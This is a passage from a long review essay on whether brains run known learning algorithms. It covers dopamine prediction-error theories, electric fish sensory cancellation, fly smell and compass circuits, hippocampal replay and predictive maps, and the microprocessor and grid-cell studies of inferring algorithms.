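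Qian and colleagues tried 21,000 combinations of ANCCR's settings on the same experiment, and none produced the right pattern. The model compares each cue's trace with an average, and that average was nearly the same in both groups.

In *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026) reply that mice may treat odours A and C as partly the same thing, since both come before water. If so, announced water still supports the memory that "an odour comes before water", which protects the response to odour A. With this assumption, ANCCR fits the data. The mice's quick learning about odour C makes the assumption plausible, but Namboodiri's laboratory added it after seeing the results.

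Their own experiment concerns how animals forget. When food stops following a cue, an animal stops responding, but it relearns very quickly if the food returns. According to ANCCR, this is because the animal remembers what came before rewards, and a period with no rewards doesn't change that memory. To erase it, the animal would need to receive rewards without the cue.

Jeong and colleagues taught mice that tones A and B each led to sugar water half the time. They then played tone A without sugar, either alone or mixed with rewarded trials of tone B. After tone B had also gone unrewarded for a while, they restored the original rule. Mice that had heard tone A alone relearned it within a few trials. Mice that had received sugar after tone B took as long as they had originally, and 40% of them never relearned tone A. Silencing dopamine neurons when mice received sugar after tone B preserved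 the memory of tone A.

A rival explanation is that animals infer a change in the rules and keep separate memories for the old and new situations. To test this, the team gave another group five days of tone A without sugar, then days of tone B with sugar. By then the mice should have stored the old memory safely, but they too were slow to relearn tone A. The type of network that Qian and colleagues had used to support TD learning also failed to reproduce the basic difference between groups. So each laboratory has found a result that the other's original model can't explain.

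### Why rare rewards teach more

Modellers usually choose the value of the learning rate, α. Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) found that the learning rate in mice depends closely on the time between rewards (*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*).

Mice heard a short tone followed by sugar water, then waited either one minute or ten minutes for the next tone. The one-minute group needed about 94 trials to learn and the ten-minute group about 9, so the total training time was about the same. Dopamine first responded to the tone after about 36 trials in the one-minute group and 4 in the ten-minute group. For waits from 30 seconds to ten minutes, the number of trials needed fell in proportion to the increase in the wait. With a one-hour wait, mice needed 3.6 trials rather than the predicted 1.3.

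The team tested several simpler explanations. Mice that had only six trials a day still learned slowly when the trials were a minute apart, so neither tiredness nor thirst explained the slow learning. Extra tones that predicted nothing didn't slow learning in mice whose trials were ten minutes apart. When the tones stayed a minute apart but sugar followed only half of them, mice needed about half as many rewards to learn, so the time between rewards matters, not the time between tones.

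ANCCR predicts this from Bayes' rule. It updates the backward association only at rewards, but it continually updates its estimates of how common rewards and cues are. The calculation makes sense only if the association and the estimates cover the same stretch of the past, so if rewards are ten times rarer, each one must change the backward association ten times as much.

Burke and colleagues also tried a TD model whose learning rate grew with the time between rewards. It roughly fitted the mice's behaviour but not their dopamine responses, and they argue that nothing in TD learning explains why the rate should change this way. The result is strong evidence against a fixed learning rate but weaker evidence against the TD error itself, because the error and the rate are separate parts of the equation.

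Their evidence about missed rewards bears more directly on whether dopamine signals a TD error. In mice that received sugar after a tone half the time, dopamine began responding to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but began dipping when the sugar was missing only after about 107. In standard TD learning, a cue gains value because the animal expects a reward, so the dip should appear at least as early as the response to the tone. A TD model in which animals learn the timing of the reward later might explain the gap.

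### Does dopamine set the learning rate?

An animal can also learn from rewards without estimating value. In policy learning, it adjusts its behaviour directly according to the results. *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action* (Coddington, Lindo and Dudman, 2023) proposes that mice learn to collect water this way and that dopamine controls how large each adjustment is.

In this model, the error is the difference between how quickly the mouse collects its water and how quickly it expected to. Dopamine determines the size of the adjustment but not its direction, which depends on other signals.

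The team tested this by briefly stimulating dopamine neurons when water arrived, roughly doubling the natural response. One group of mice received the stimulation only if they had licked in anticipation, and another only if they had not. The mice stimulated after licking ended up licking less than controls, while those stimulated after not licking ended up licking more. This is the opposite of what would happen if dopamine simply strengthened whatever the mouse had just done.

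The proposed explanation is that a mouse that licks in advance already collects water almost as fast as it can. Chance variations are more likely to make it slower than expected than to make it faster, so extra learning on those trials weakens the behaviour. A mouse that doesn't lick in advance has more room to improve, so extra learning helps it. The groups had only five and six mice, but the opposite effects matched the learning-rate model and none of the four alternatives the team simulated.

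The strength of the stimulation also mattered. A longer and stronger pulse after licking made mice lick more, as in an ordinary reinforcement experiment. In a separate test, the team paired a flash of light with stimulation for five days. Dopamine neurons began responding to the flash when the pulse was about five times as strong as a natural reward response, but not when it was close to natural strength.

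These results raise doubts about the optogenetic blocking experiment, in which Steinberg and colleagues stimulated dopamine neurons for one second, whereas natural bursts in Coddington's task lasted 0.2 seconds or less. However, Campbell and colleagues produced a learned response to an odour with stimulation of natural strength. The response was so weak that Coddington's team could have missed an effect of that size.

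### Movement and habit

Mice that expect water often move towards it. If dopamine controlled the force of those movements, its activity would rise with expected reward and might look like part of a prediction error.

In *Dopamine dynamics during stimulus-reward learning in mice can be explained by performance* (2025), Bakhurin, Hughes and colleagues used force sensors to detect small movements in mice whose heads were held still. Some dopamine neurons fired when the mice pushed forward and others when they pushed backward, even during spontaneous movement. They argue that changes in force and licking explain how reward size, probability and omission affect dopamine activity, and that dopamine adjusts behaviour in the moment rather than driving learning.

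The experiment shows that researchers need to measure movement carefully, but movement does not easily explain dopamine's lasting effects. In Steinberg's experiment, rats behaved differently a day after the stimulation, with the laser off. Coddington and colleagues also increased the dopamine response to a familiar cue in trained mice, and the mice still licked about 2.3 times a second on those trials.

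Dopamine may both drive learning and affect behaviour immediately. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, although they come from the laboratories that defend the TD account. *Striatal dopamine signals internal states related to behavioral performance over prolonged timescales* reports that brief dopamine signals in monkeys carried both prediction errors and information about how well the animal was performing over tens to hundreds of trials.

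Another possibility is that dopamine carries different errors to different parts of the striatum. Greenstreet and colleagues (2025) studied mice that listened to sounds and moved left or right for a reward. In the tail of the striatum, its rear part, dopamine responses to movement shrank as the mice began reliably making the same movement after a given sound. The researchers called this signal an action prediction error, the difference between the action taken and how strongly that action was expected. If a mouse moves left after a sound 90% of the time, moving left again gives an error of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

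This error does not depend on the reward's value. It can strengthen an action simply because the animal keeps repeating it, which would help form habits. In this account, the animal uses value learning to find an action that works, and repetition then makes the action automatic. The finding is compatible with a TD error in the lower striatum, but it means dopamine may signal more than one quantity.

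### Surprises that don't change value

Suppose a rat expects banana-flavoured milk and gets equally good chocolate milk. Its reward is no better or worse than expected, so the ordinary TD error is zero. Kahnt and Schoenbaum (2025) reviewed evidence that dopamine neurons can still respond to such changes, and that dopamine helps animals learn what will happen as well as how good it will be.

*Dopamine errors drive excitatory and inhibitory components of backward conditioning* (Seitz, Hoang and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which rats received a reward first and a cue afterwards. The rats learned both that the cue was connected with that particular reward and that it came when the reward was over. Suppressing dopamine neurons at the change from reward to cue prevented both kinds of learning. If dopamine only raised or lowered a cue's value, it would be hard to explain why it was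 needed to learn associations that have opposite effects on behaviour.

One response keeps the TD rule but applies it to more than reward. A learner could predict features such as sweetness, flavour or location, with a separate error for each. Gardner, Schoenbaum and Gershman proposed a model like this in 2018. But a single number broadcast to the striatum wouldn't identify which prediction was wrong. Different dopamine neurons would have to carry different errors, or the receiving cells would need that information from elsewhere.

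### Why dopamine rises on the way to a goal

In 2013 Howe and colleagues found that dopamine rose steadily as rats ran through a maze towards a reward. Researchers call this pattern a dopamine ramp. These ramps can continue long after an animal has mastered the task, whereas in ordinary TD learning the errors along a familiar route should disappear.

In the teleport experiment, a sudden move towards the goal produced a brief spike in dopamine on top of the ramp, and longer jumps produced larger spikes. This result is evidence against the explanation that dopamine in these tasks represents value itself, which rises near a reward. If dopamine represented value, the move should have raised it to a new level.

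A newer model explains ramps by giving the brain two ways to estimate value. The striatum stores values and updates them slowly. A world model, probably in the frontal cortex, knows how far away the goal is and can infer its value after only a few visits. The two estimates enter the error unequally:

δ = reward + γ × mixed value of the next place − stored value of the present place

The mixed value combines the inferred and stored values. Suppose it is an even mix, the stored values are still 0, and the next three places on a route have inferred values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Without discounting, the errors are 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45, so they form a ramp. The errors shrink as the stored values catch up.

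The old prediction uses only the stored value because the error has to correct that value. In simulations, this arrangement learned the stored values faster than ordinary TD learning did. Adding the inferred values to both sides of the subtraction made learning slower than ordinary TD learning.

The model also explains why ramps appear within a few trials of finding a new reward but fade only after long training. In one maze experiment, a reward at a goal made the next ramp larger even when the rat took a different route. Ordinary TD learning would not yet have updated the values along that route, but a world model could update them all at once. Silencing the path from the frontal cortex to the dopamine neurons would be a direct test, since it should remove the ramps and slow the learning of stored values.

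Namboodiri's laboratory connects ramps to timing instead. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* reports that mice showed ramps only when the gap between trials was short compared with the length of a trial. ANCCR can explain this because the gap affects how far back the animal searches for causes. The two-system model would need a further assumption to explain why the world model matters less when trials are far apart.

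### Optimistic and pessimistic neurons

Some of the best evidence for a connection between dopamine and machine learning comes from differences between dopamine neurons that researchers had previously averaged together. In distributional reinforcement learning, the learner predicts how likely each possible reward is, rather than just the average reward. Engineers adopted it because it improved performance on many tasks.

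Dabney and colleagues at DeepMind and Harvard proposed in 2020 that the brain does something similar. In their model, some neurons learn more from good surprises and others learn more from bad ones. Suppose a cue leads to a reward of either 0 or 10, with equal probability:

| Neuron | Learning rate for positive errors | Learning rate for negative errors | Prediction after learning | Error if the reward is 6 |
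|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0.02 | 0.18 | 1 | +5 |
| Balanced | 0.10 | 0.10 | 5 | +1 |
| Optimistic | 0.18 | 0.02 | 9 | −3 |

The optimistic neuron settles at 9 because its changes then cancel out. A reward of 10 raises its prediction by 0.18 × 1, and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.02 × 9. If the reward were always 5, all three neurons would predict 5. The spread between their predictions therefore gives the animal a measure of how uncertain the reward is, which the average alone can't provide.

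Dabney and colleagues looked for this pattern in recordings from mice that received water drops of seven sizes at random. As the model predicts, the same drop could excite one dopamine neuron and inhibit another. Some variety is normal in any group of cells, but these neurons also differed in the way the model predicts. Those that needed a larger drop to switch from a dip in firing to a burst tended to respond more strongly to positive errors than to negative ones. The researchers could also estimate the range of drop sizes from the neurons' responses.

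In *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025) then found that neurons in the striatum of mice represented the variance of a reward as well as its average. D1 neurons favoured the high end of the range, and D2 neurons favoured the low end. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted the information about the range but left the average intact. This supports a role for dopamine in distributional learning, but it also suggests that the striatum can hold average values without a normal dopamine supply, which the simplest version of the TD theory does not easily explain.

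Masset and colleagues (2025) found a similar variety in how dopamine neurons discount future rewards. They trained mice with cues that predicted water after different delays. As the delay grew, the response to the cue fell steeply in some neurons and gradually in others. Machine learning researchers had already built learning algorithms that use several discount factors.

Several discount factors let an animal separate the size of a reward from its delay. For a neuron with a discount factor of 0.9 per second, a reward of 1 in two seconds and a reward of 0.9 in one second are both worth 0.81. For a neuron with a discount factor of 0.5, they are worth 0.25 and 0.45. Together, the two neurons can distinguish rewards that the first neuron alone could not.

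### How much can a choice of states explain?

In Qian's experiment, four TD models used the same learning rule but made different predictions because they divided the wait into different states. *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), a commentary on that experiment, treats the hidden-state model's success as support for TD learning. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* (2025), Qü, Tai and colleagues also found signs that dopamine depends on what an animal infers about its situation.

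Namboodiri considers this flexibility a serious problem. He argues in The Transmitter that TD theory doesn't specify an animal's states, so researchers can keep changing them until a model fits. If every failure counts against only one version of the theory, no experiment can prove the theory itself wrong. Uchida, also writing in The Transmitter, agrees that TD learning is a broad class of models and concludes that a fair test should target something they all share.

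The teleport experiment comes close to such a test, because it measures the response to a sudden change in value without depending much on how the model divides up the corridor. Campbell and colleagues went further by creating the value signal in untrained mice. Researchers can also limit their freedom to choose a model's states by making a network learn them from the cues and rewards an animal receives. In Qian and colleagues' study, networks with at most 50 units developed something like the hidden states that researchers had designed by hand. However, the training method was not biologically realistic, and the same approach later failed on Jeong's memory experiment.

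Modellers can change the predicted response to almost any cue by choosing different states, but this can't explain dopamine ramps that persist after learning. Once a basic TD learner has finished learning, its average error must be zero in every state it can recognise. To account for the ramps, theorists have changed how the error is calculated or added a second source of value.

There is strong evidence that many dopamine neurons projecting to the lower striatum signal something close to a TD error, and that changing their activity can change what an animal learns. It is much less clear whether the brain uses that signal mainly to correct stored values, set a learning rate or identify causes, and the answer may vary between brain regions. Schultz, whose recordings started the debate, concluded in *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* that the various dopamine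 signals seem to defy any simple unifying concept.

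## Which other brain circuits carry out a known algorithm?

Researchers have also matched algorithms to the fruit fly's smell circuit and compass, the hippocampus, and a lobe in the brains of electric fish. Three questions help judge each match. Can researchers state the computation exactly enough to program it? Have they found the cells and connections that perform it? Has anyone altered the circuit and seen the effect the algorithm predicts?

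A match between a circuit and an algorithm can pass one test and fail the others. For example, an equation may fit recordings from cells whose wiring is unknown, and a complete wiring map may be consistent with several equations.

### How electric fish cancel their own signals

The African elephantnose fish and its relatives find prey partly by sensing the weak electric fields of worms and insects. They also produce much stronger electric pulses to communicate and to sense nearby objects. Each pulse sets the prey-sensing receptors ringing for 100 to 200 milliseconds, often until the next pulse. If the brain ignored those receptors after every pulse, the fish would hardly ever sense prey.

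*A History of Corollary Discharge* (Fukutomi and Carlson, 2020) describes the experiment in which Curtis Bell discovered the solution around 1980. Bell paralysed a fish with a drug that silenced its electric organ but not the brain's command to fire it, and delivered an artificial pulse at each command. Neurons in the electrosensory lobe responded strongly at first, but much less after several minutes. When Bell stopped the pulses, the neurons responded to the command alone, with an upside-down version of their original response to the pulse. They had learned a "negative image" that cancelled the pulse's effect. Without the pulses, the negative image gradually faded.

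The learning works as follows:

1. When the brain commands a pulse, it sends a copy of the command to the electrosensory lobe.
2. Small cells called granule cells turn the copy into many signals with different delays.
3. A larger cell adds these signals, weighted by the strength of each connection, to the input from the skin.
4. Each connection grows slightly stronger whenever it is active, but it weakens if the larger cell fires a "broad spike" just afterwards.

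In simplified form, the rule for the connections active at a delay d after the command is:

change in w(d) = a − b × s(d)

Here w(d) is the strength of those connections, s(d) is the average number of broad spikes that follow them, and a and b are small positive numbers. The changes stop when s(d) equals a/b. If a is 0.01 and b is 0.1, the connections stop changing when one command in ten produces a spike at that delay. This ratio is the same for every delay, so the cell's response becomes flat and the effect of the pulse disappears. Prey signals remain because they don't arrive at a fixed time after the command.

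Like temporal-difference (TD) learning, this rule uses an error to correct a prediction, but it needs no reward. The 1997 dopamine model assumed a set of signals with different delays, and Nathaniel Sawtell's group recorded such signals in the fish's granule cells.

Enikolopov, Abbott and Sawtell (2018), in *Internally Generated Predictions Enhance Neural and Behavioral Detection of Sensory Stimuli*, tested whether the cancellation helps fish detect prey. They gave paralysed fish weak, prey-like electrical signals along with artificial pulses. The lobe's output neurons detected the prey signals better when the pulses came with the fish's commands than when identical pulses came at other times. When the researchers introduced a new pulse, detection fell and then recovered over 10 to 20 minutes. A fish that notices something new briefly sends commands faster, and this behavioural reaction also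 shrank and recovered over the same period.

The team then injected a drug that stops connections from weakening but still lets them strengthen. This sets b to zero in the equation, so the connections should keep strengthening. Most granule cells fire soon after the command, so the strengthening should produce mainly a large early response. The output neurons developed this response, and the fish reacted much less to prey signals. A computer model with weakening turned off produced the same early peak without further adjustment. The drug distorted the negative image but didn't remove it. Enikolopov and colleagues had no drug that blocks strengthening, so they couldn't test a fish that had learned no prediction at all.

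Researchers have since had to expand the original account, which treated each neuron as learning alone. About 90% of the granule cells' connections go to an intermediate layer, which inhibits the output neurons. This creates a credit assignment problem, because changes in the intermediate layer have to help the output layer. In *Continual Learning in a Multi-Layer Network of an Electric Fish*, Muller, Zadina and colleagues (2019) found that the intermediate cells use broad spikes to learn and narrow spikes to pass on the result. Two types of these cells learn opposite corrections, and the position of their fibres suggests that each type connects to the output neurons that need its correction.

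The fish therefore appears to solve the problem without backpropagation. But its solution relies on wiring that matches two kinds of correction to two kinds of output neuron. A network that has to learn language or chess couldn't have all the corrections it will need set up in advance.

Another finding complicates the rule. *Generalization of learned responses in the mormyrid electrosensory lobe* reports that cancellation learned at one pulse rate carries over to other rates, a result the original model did not reproduce.

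The Zuckerman Institute's *Electric Fish Keep From Blinding Themselves With These Brain Cells* describes a wiring map from September 2026, which shows that the lobe always pairs fast-learning cells with slow-learning ones. The fast cells also pick up random noise, while the slow cells keep the prediction stable. The fish also adjusts the timing of the command copy before it reaches the lobe. WashU's *New research reveals how brains update their predictions* reports that hormones can lengthen a fish's pulse within days, and that researchers traced the matching change in timing to one small group of neurons.

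The error-correcting rule still holds after all these additions, and it also appears outside electric fish. Skates use a similar circuit to cancel the electrical effects of their own breathing. When experimenters repeatedly played a sound as mice licked, neurons at an early stage of hearing came to respond less to that sound.

### Smell as a search for similar items

A search engine that looks for similar images can't compare each new picture with billions of others in full detail. One shortcut is locality-sensitive hashing, which gives each item a short tag so that similar items tend to get similar tags. The program then compares only the tags.

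A fly has a related problem. If it learns that one smell leads to sugar, it should react the same way to a slightly different version of that smell. Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha (2017), in *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem*, proposed that its brain gives each smell a tag in three steps:

1. Fifty types of smell receptor send signals to fifty matching channels, which adjust for the strength of the smell.
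2. The channels connect to about 2,000 neurons called Kenyon cells. Each Kenyon cell adds up the signals from about six channels, chosen more or less at random.
3. A single large neuron, called APL, inhibits the Kenyon cells and silences all but the most active 5%. The remaining 100 or so are the tag.

Engineers usually make tags by compressing the data into fewer numbers, whereas the fly expands fifty channels into 2,000 cells and then keeps only a few. Dasgupta and colleagues proved that random connections like the fly's preserve similarity. They also compared the two methods on sets of 10,000 images or words. The fly's method found similar items more accurately even when both methods used the same number of operations. A larger expansion, closer to the fly's own, took more operations but improved accuracy further. With very short tags for handwritten digits, this larger version scored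 44.8%, compared with 16.0% for the standard method.

The fly's procedure is therefore a useful algorithm in its own right. But the comparison used no data from flies, so it doesn't show that flies use their tags to search for similar smells.

Later studies support the general layout of the circuit but not every detail. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* counted nearly 2,600 Kenyon cells on each side of one fly's brain, compared with 1,917 on the mapped side of another fly's brain. *Evolution of connectivity architecture in the Drosophila mushroom body* found randomised input in three fly species. However, *Hybrid neural networks in the mushroom body drive olfactory preference in Drosophila* (Cheng, Charng and colleagues, 2025) found that the wiring is partly patterned.

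The third step also looks more complicated than it did in 2017. APL inhibits nearby cells more strongly than distant ones, so it can act like several separate neurons, according to *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body*. This conflicts with the idea of a single cutoff for all the Kenyon cells. The inhibition can also change. *Conflicting adaptations in an inhibitory feedback circuit* (2026) found that APL inhibited Kenyon cells less after they had been kept overactive for a day.

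Experiments confirm that APL matters for learning, but the results are mixed. Fly larvae with a silenced APL were worse at learning to connect a smell with sugar, although they liked both as much as before. In adult flies, reducing APL's inhibitory transmitter improved simple smell learning but impaired relearning when the experimenters swapped the smells. *A single GABAergic neuron mediates feedback of odor-evoked signals* discusses both adult results.

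Even a clear result would not distinguish hashing from other algorithms, because many of them benefit from having only a few active cells. *A neural theory for counting memories* proposes that the same part of the fly's brain counts how often the fly has encountered a smell. The circuit could do both, but its wiring alone doesn't show which computation the fly depends on.

### A compass made of neurons

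A walking fly keeps track of which way it is facing, even in the dark. The calculation is simple:

new heading = old heading + turning speed × time

To carry it out, the brain has to store an angle and update it smoothly. In the 1990s theorists suggested that a ring of neurons could do this, with each neuron standing for a direction. They were trying to explain cells in rats that fire when the animal faces a particular way. Such a network is called a ring attractor, and it works like this:

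1. Neurons that are close together on the ring excite each other, while activity anywhere on the ring inhibits the rest. Only one bump of activity can survive, and its position represents the heading.
2. The bump sustains itself, so the fly remembers its heading when it stands still.
3. Two further sets of neurons copy the bump's position and send it back to the ring, one set shifted clockwise and the other counterclockwise.
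4. When the fly turns, one set becomes more active than the other and pushes the bump round.
5. Landmarks correct the errors that build up.

The ring is physically visible in the fly, where the compass neurons connect to a ring-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit* describes the two shifted sets of connections.

In 2017 Sung Soo Kim and colleagues used light to create an artificial bump at a chosen position on the ring. The original bump disappeared and the circuit maintained the new one, as a ring attractor should. *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* describes a more recent experiment that connected the bump to behaviour. While a fly was walking in a steady direction, the researchers made the bump jump by briefly stimulating one of the sets of neurons that move it. The fly typically turned as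 if to correct its course, in a direction that depended on which way the bump had jumped. In 40% of trials, the turn brought the bump back to where it had started.

Wiring maps provide weaker evidence because they don't give the exact strength of each connection. *Reverse Engineering and Robotics as Tools for Analyzing Neural Circuits* assumed that the circuit was a ring attractor and searched for connection strengths that would make it one. It found some, which shows that the wiring can support this algorithm, but Kim's experiment is better evidence that the circuit actually uses it.

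The match is also less complete in mammals. Rodents' direction cells behave as if they formed a ring, but *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* notes that researchers have not been able to measure how these cells are connected.

### Replay in the hippocampus

The hippocampus contains place cells, each of which fires when an animal is in a particular location. As a rat runs along a track, its place cells fire in sequence. When the rat later rests or sleeps, some of them repeat the sequence in a burst lasting a fraction of a second. These bursts accompany brief electrical waves called ripples.

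In 2006, David Foster and Matthew Wilson recorded place cells in rats that ran back and forth between rewards. When the rats paused, the cells often replayed the route in reverse. According to *Hippocampal Sequences During Exploration*, this reverse replay happened even after the first lap of a new track.

Reverse replay could speed up TD learning. Suppose a track has four places, A to D, with a reward of 1 at the end of D. The learning rate is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. On the first lap, only D gains value. Each later lap extends value back by one place, so A gains value only on the fourth. But if the learner replays C, B and A in that order after the first lap, it can correct each value using the one it has just updated. C becomes 0.9, B 0.81 and A 0.729.

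The recordings show the order in which the cells fired, but not whether the replay changed any stored values. The idea that it did is attractive because game-playing programs also learn from stored experience.

Researchers have tested replay by interrupting ripples. Interrupting them during sleep impairs spatial learning, according to *The CRISP theory of hippocampal function in episodic memory*, which also cites evidence that replay matters while animals are awake. However, *Disruption of awake sharp-wave ripples does not affect memorization of locations* (2024) found no effect when animals repeatedly had to memorise new locations. Replay may help with only some kinds of memory. Interrupting a ripple also stops everything else that happens during it, so these experiments can't show whether the reverse order matters. To test that, researchers would need to change the replay order while leaving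 the ripple intact.

### A map of future places

Kimberly Stachenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2017 that place cells also represent where an animal is likely to go next. Their theory uses the successor representation, a table of how often a learner expects to visit each place from its present position. The table discounts later visits the same way TD learning discounts later rewards.

Suppose an animal always walks from A to B to C and then stops, and the discount factor is 0.9. Starting from A, the expected visits are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. The value of A is the sum of each of these numbers multiplied by the reward in that place:

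V(A) = 1 × reward at A + 0.9 × reward at B + 0.81 × reward at C

A reward of 10 at C makes A worth 8.1. If the reward moves to B, the animal can work out that A is now worth 9 without relearning the whole route. An ordinary TD learner would have to correct its values step by step.

The TD rule can learn this table too, by treating each visit to a place as if it were a reward:

M(A, C) ← M(A, C) + α × [visit + γM(B, C) − M(A, C)]

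M(A, C) is the expected number of visits to C starting from A. "Visit" is 1 if the animal is in C now and 0 otherwise, so in this example it is 0.

According to the theory, the place cell for C should fire most at C, but also somewhat at A and B because they lead there. *Successor-like representation guides the prediction of future events in human visual cortex* (Ekman, Kusch and colleagues, 2023) reports some evidence for this kind of prediction in people. After volunteers repeatedly saw a sequence of four items, brain scans showed activity resembling a successor representation in the visual cortex and hippocampus.

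Nobody has yet identified a circuit that calculates the table. *Rapid learning of predictive maps with STDP and theta phase precession* (George, de Cothi and colleagues, 2023) proposed that the hippocampus could learn it from the timing of place cells' spikes. *A predictive map learned from diverse entorhinal inputs* (2026) instead models place cells as built from several kinds of input, including grid cells, and tries to explain why place cells reorganise when the context changes. These models show that neurons could learn a predictive map, but not that the hippocampus learns one in either way.

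The successor representation is also limited as an account of animal intelligence, because it adapts quickly when a reward moves but not when a familiar route closes. Its expected visits depend on the old route. In experiments from the 1940s, rats still found a reward efficiently after the maze changed shape. A stored table of expected visits can't easily explain this unless the rats could also plan.

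### How dopamine compares

| Case | Is the computation exact? | Is the circuit known? | Has an intervention confirmed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Yes, once the modeller chooses the states | Partly | It changes learning, but rival theories explain some results |
| Electric fish | Yes | Yes, in detail | Largely |
| Fly smell | Yes, but other algorithms also fit | Mostly | Only for the inhibition step |
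| Fly compass | Yes | Yes, except for exact connection strengths | Yes |
| Replay | The sequences are clear, but not what they compute | Partly | Results are mixed |
| Predictive map | Yes | No | Not yet |

The electric fish and the fly compass match known algorithms more clearly than dopamine does, partly because experimenters know the correct output. The fish should stop responding to its own pulse, and the bump of activity in the fly's compass should follow the fly's heading. The correct value of a situation is much harder to know, because it depends on which states the modeler chooses.

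Both circuits also do narrow jobs. One cancels an animal's own electrical pulses, and the other keeps track of which way an animal is facing. A program that could do only these two jobs couldn't learn mathematics. If only narrow circuits run simple algorithms, copying them would do little to produce general intelligence.

But the clearest matches may come from such circuits partly because they are easier to map and researchers can control almost everything that reaches them. Larger brain areas might run equally simple algorithms that are harder to detect. Researchers also tend to recognise algorithms they already know. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, finds that wiring maps of the senses other than vision have more often confirmed existing models than produced unexpected ones. If general intelligence depends on an algorithm nobody has invented, a search for known algorithms could easily miss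 it.

Some of the algorithms appear to have broader uses. TD learning can improve any behaviour that leads to rewards, whether the task involves food, navigation or a game. Replay could help with any experience that has an order. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* lists hippocampal cells that represent time, sound frequency, other animals and evidence for a decision, as well as places. A predictive map could use any of these as its states.

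This is the best reason to think that known brain algorithms could contribute to general intelligence. However, the evidence is weaker for the more general algorithms. Like TD learning, replay and predictive maps also need another process to supply useful states.

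## How can we tell which algorithm a brain runs, and how much detail can a copy leave out?

Theorists already had an algorithm to compare with the recordings for dopamine and the fly's compass, but nobody has a candidate for most of the brain. Researchers there have to infer the algorithm from wiring, recordings and the effects of damage, and they can't easily check their conclusions because nobody knows the right answer.

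### Neuroscience on a computer chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscience's usual methods on the MOS 6502, a processor that engineers understand completely. The chip, used in the Apple I computer, has 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches), and other researchers had already worked out its full wiring from microscope photographs. Jonas and Kording simulated the chip as it started up three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as a behaviour.

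An engineer would explain that the chip repeats a cycle in which it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out (by adding two numbers, for example) and stores the result. The part that adds is made of smaller adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether the methods of neuroscience would lead to an explanation like this.

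"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports the effects of removing single transistors from a simulated chip that ran three video games. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the other 385 stopped some games but not others. Those transistors belong to general-purpose circuits, such as adders, that only some of the games needed, but a researcher who saw only these results might conclude that the chip has transistors specific to Donkey Kong.

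Recordings of the chip's activity were also misleading. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest pixel on the screen had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting brightness. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms much like those in brains, but these were by-products of the computation.

Other methods recovered part of the truth. One common technique infers that region X influences region Y if X's past activity helps predict Y's future activity. It correctly detected that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. During Pitfall, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another technique reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing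 memory, but knowing about those signals doesn't explain how the chip computes.

A chip differs from a brain in many ways, and Jonas and Kording warn against generalising too freely. They also made the task harder by using whole games, which engage many circuits at once. They suggest that the damage experiments would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Research on the electric fish and the fly compass had the advantage of focusing on a single task.

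The experiment therefore suggests that researchers are unlikely to find an algorithm by collecting data without a hypothesis, though they might still recognise one they already have in mind. Jonas and Kording think the right structure would be reasonably easy to test if someone could guess it. For example, a researcher who understood binary numbers could look for an adder. But guessing is difficult because the number of possible models of the brain is enormous.

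### When an artificial network looks like a brain

One way to guess which algorithm a brain runs is to train an artificial network on a task that animals perform, then examine the network's units. If they behave like neurons, the brain may solve the task in the same way. Researchers have debated this inference most thoroughly for grid cells.

Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which lies next to the hippocampus. Each one fires at many places as an animal moves around a room, and those places form a hexagonal pattern. Cells in the same group, called a module, have patterns with the same spacing and orientation but shifted relative to one another. Grid cells seem to support path integration, in which an animal keeps track of its position from its own movements.

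*If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) explains why a repeating pattern suits this job. If each place had its own cell, a step north would always move the activity to the next cell north, but 20 cells could label only 20 places. Combinations of the same 20 cells could in principle label about a million, but if the combinations were arbitrary, the brain would have to learn separately what follows each one.

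Modules offer a compromise. Suppose an animal walks along a line, and one module repeats every three steps while another repeats every four. Position 5 corresponds to cell 2 in the first module and cell 1 in the second, counting from 0. After one more step, each module moves on by one, to cells 0 and 2. Together, the modules have only seven cells but can label 12 positions before repeating.

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues trained a network to do path integration in a simulated square room. The network received the speed and turning of a simulated rat and had to predict the activity of place cells and of cells that signal direction. Of the 512 units in one of its layers, 129 developed grid-like patterns. The spacings of these patterns fell into three clusters, with each spacing about 1.5 times the next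 smaller one. That ratio is within the range found in rodents. Across 100 retrainings, an average of 23% of the units were grid-like.

Grid-like units appeared only when the training included some form of regularisation, such as dropout, which here meant randomly silencing half the layer's units at each step. Banino and colleagues still described the patterns as emerging in "a generic network trained to path integrate".

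In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) tested how general the result was by training more than 11,000 networks with different architectures, training methods and ways of reporting position. Most of the networks learned to track position to within 10 centimetres. Very few developed grid-like units, even though the team counted a network as a possible success if a single unit passed the threshold.

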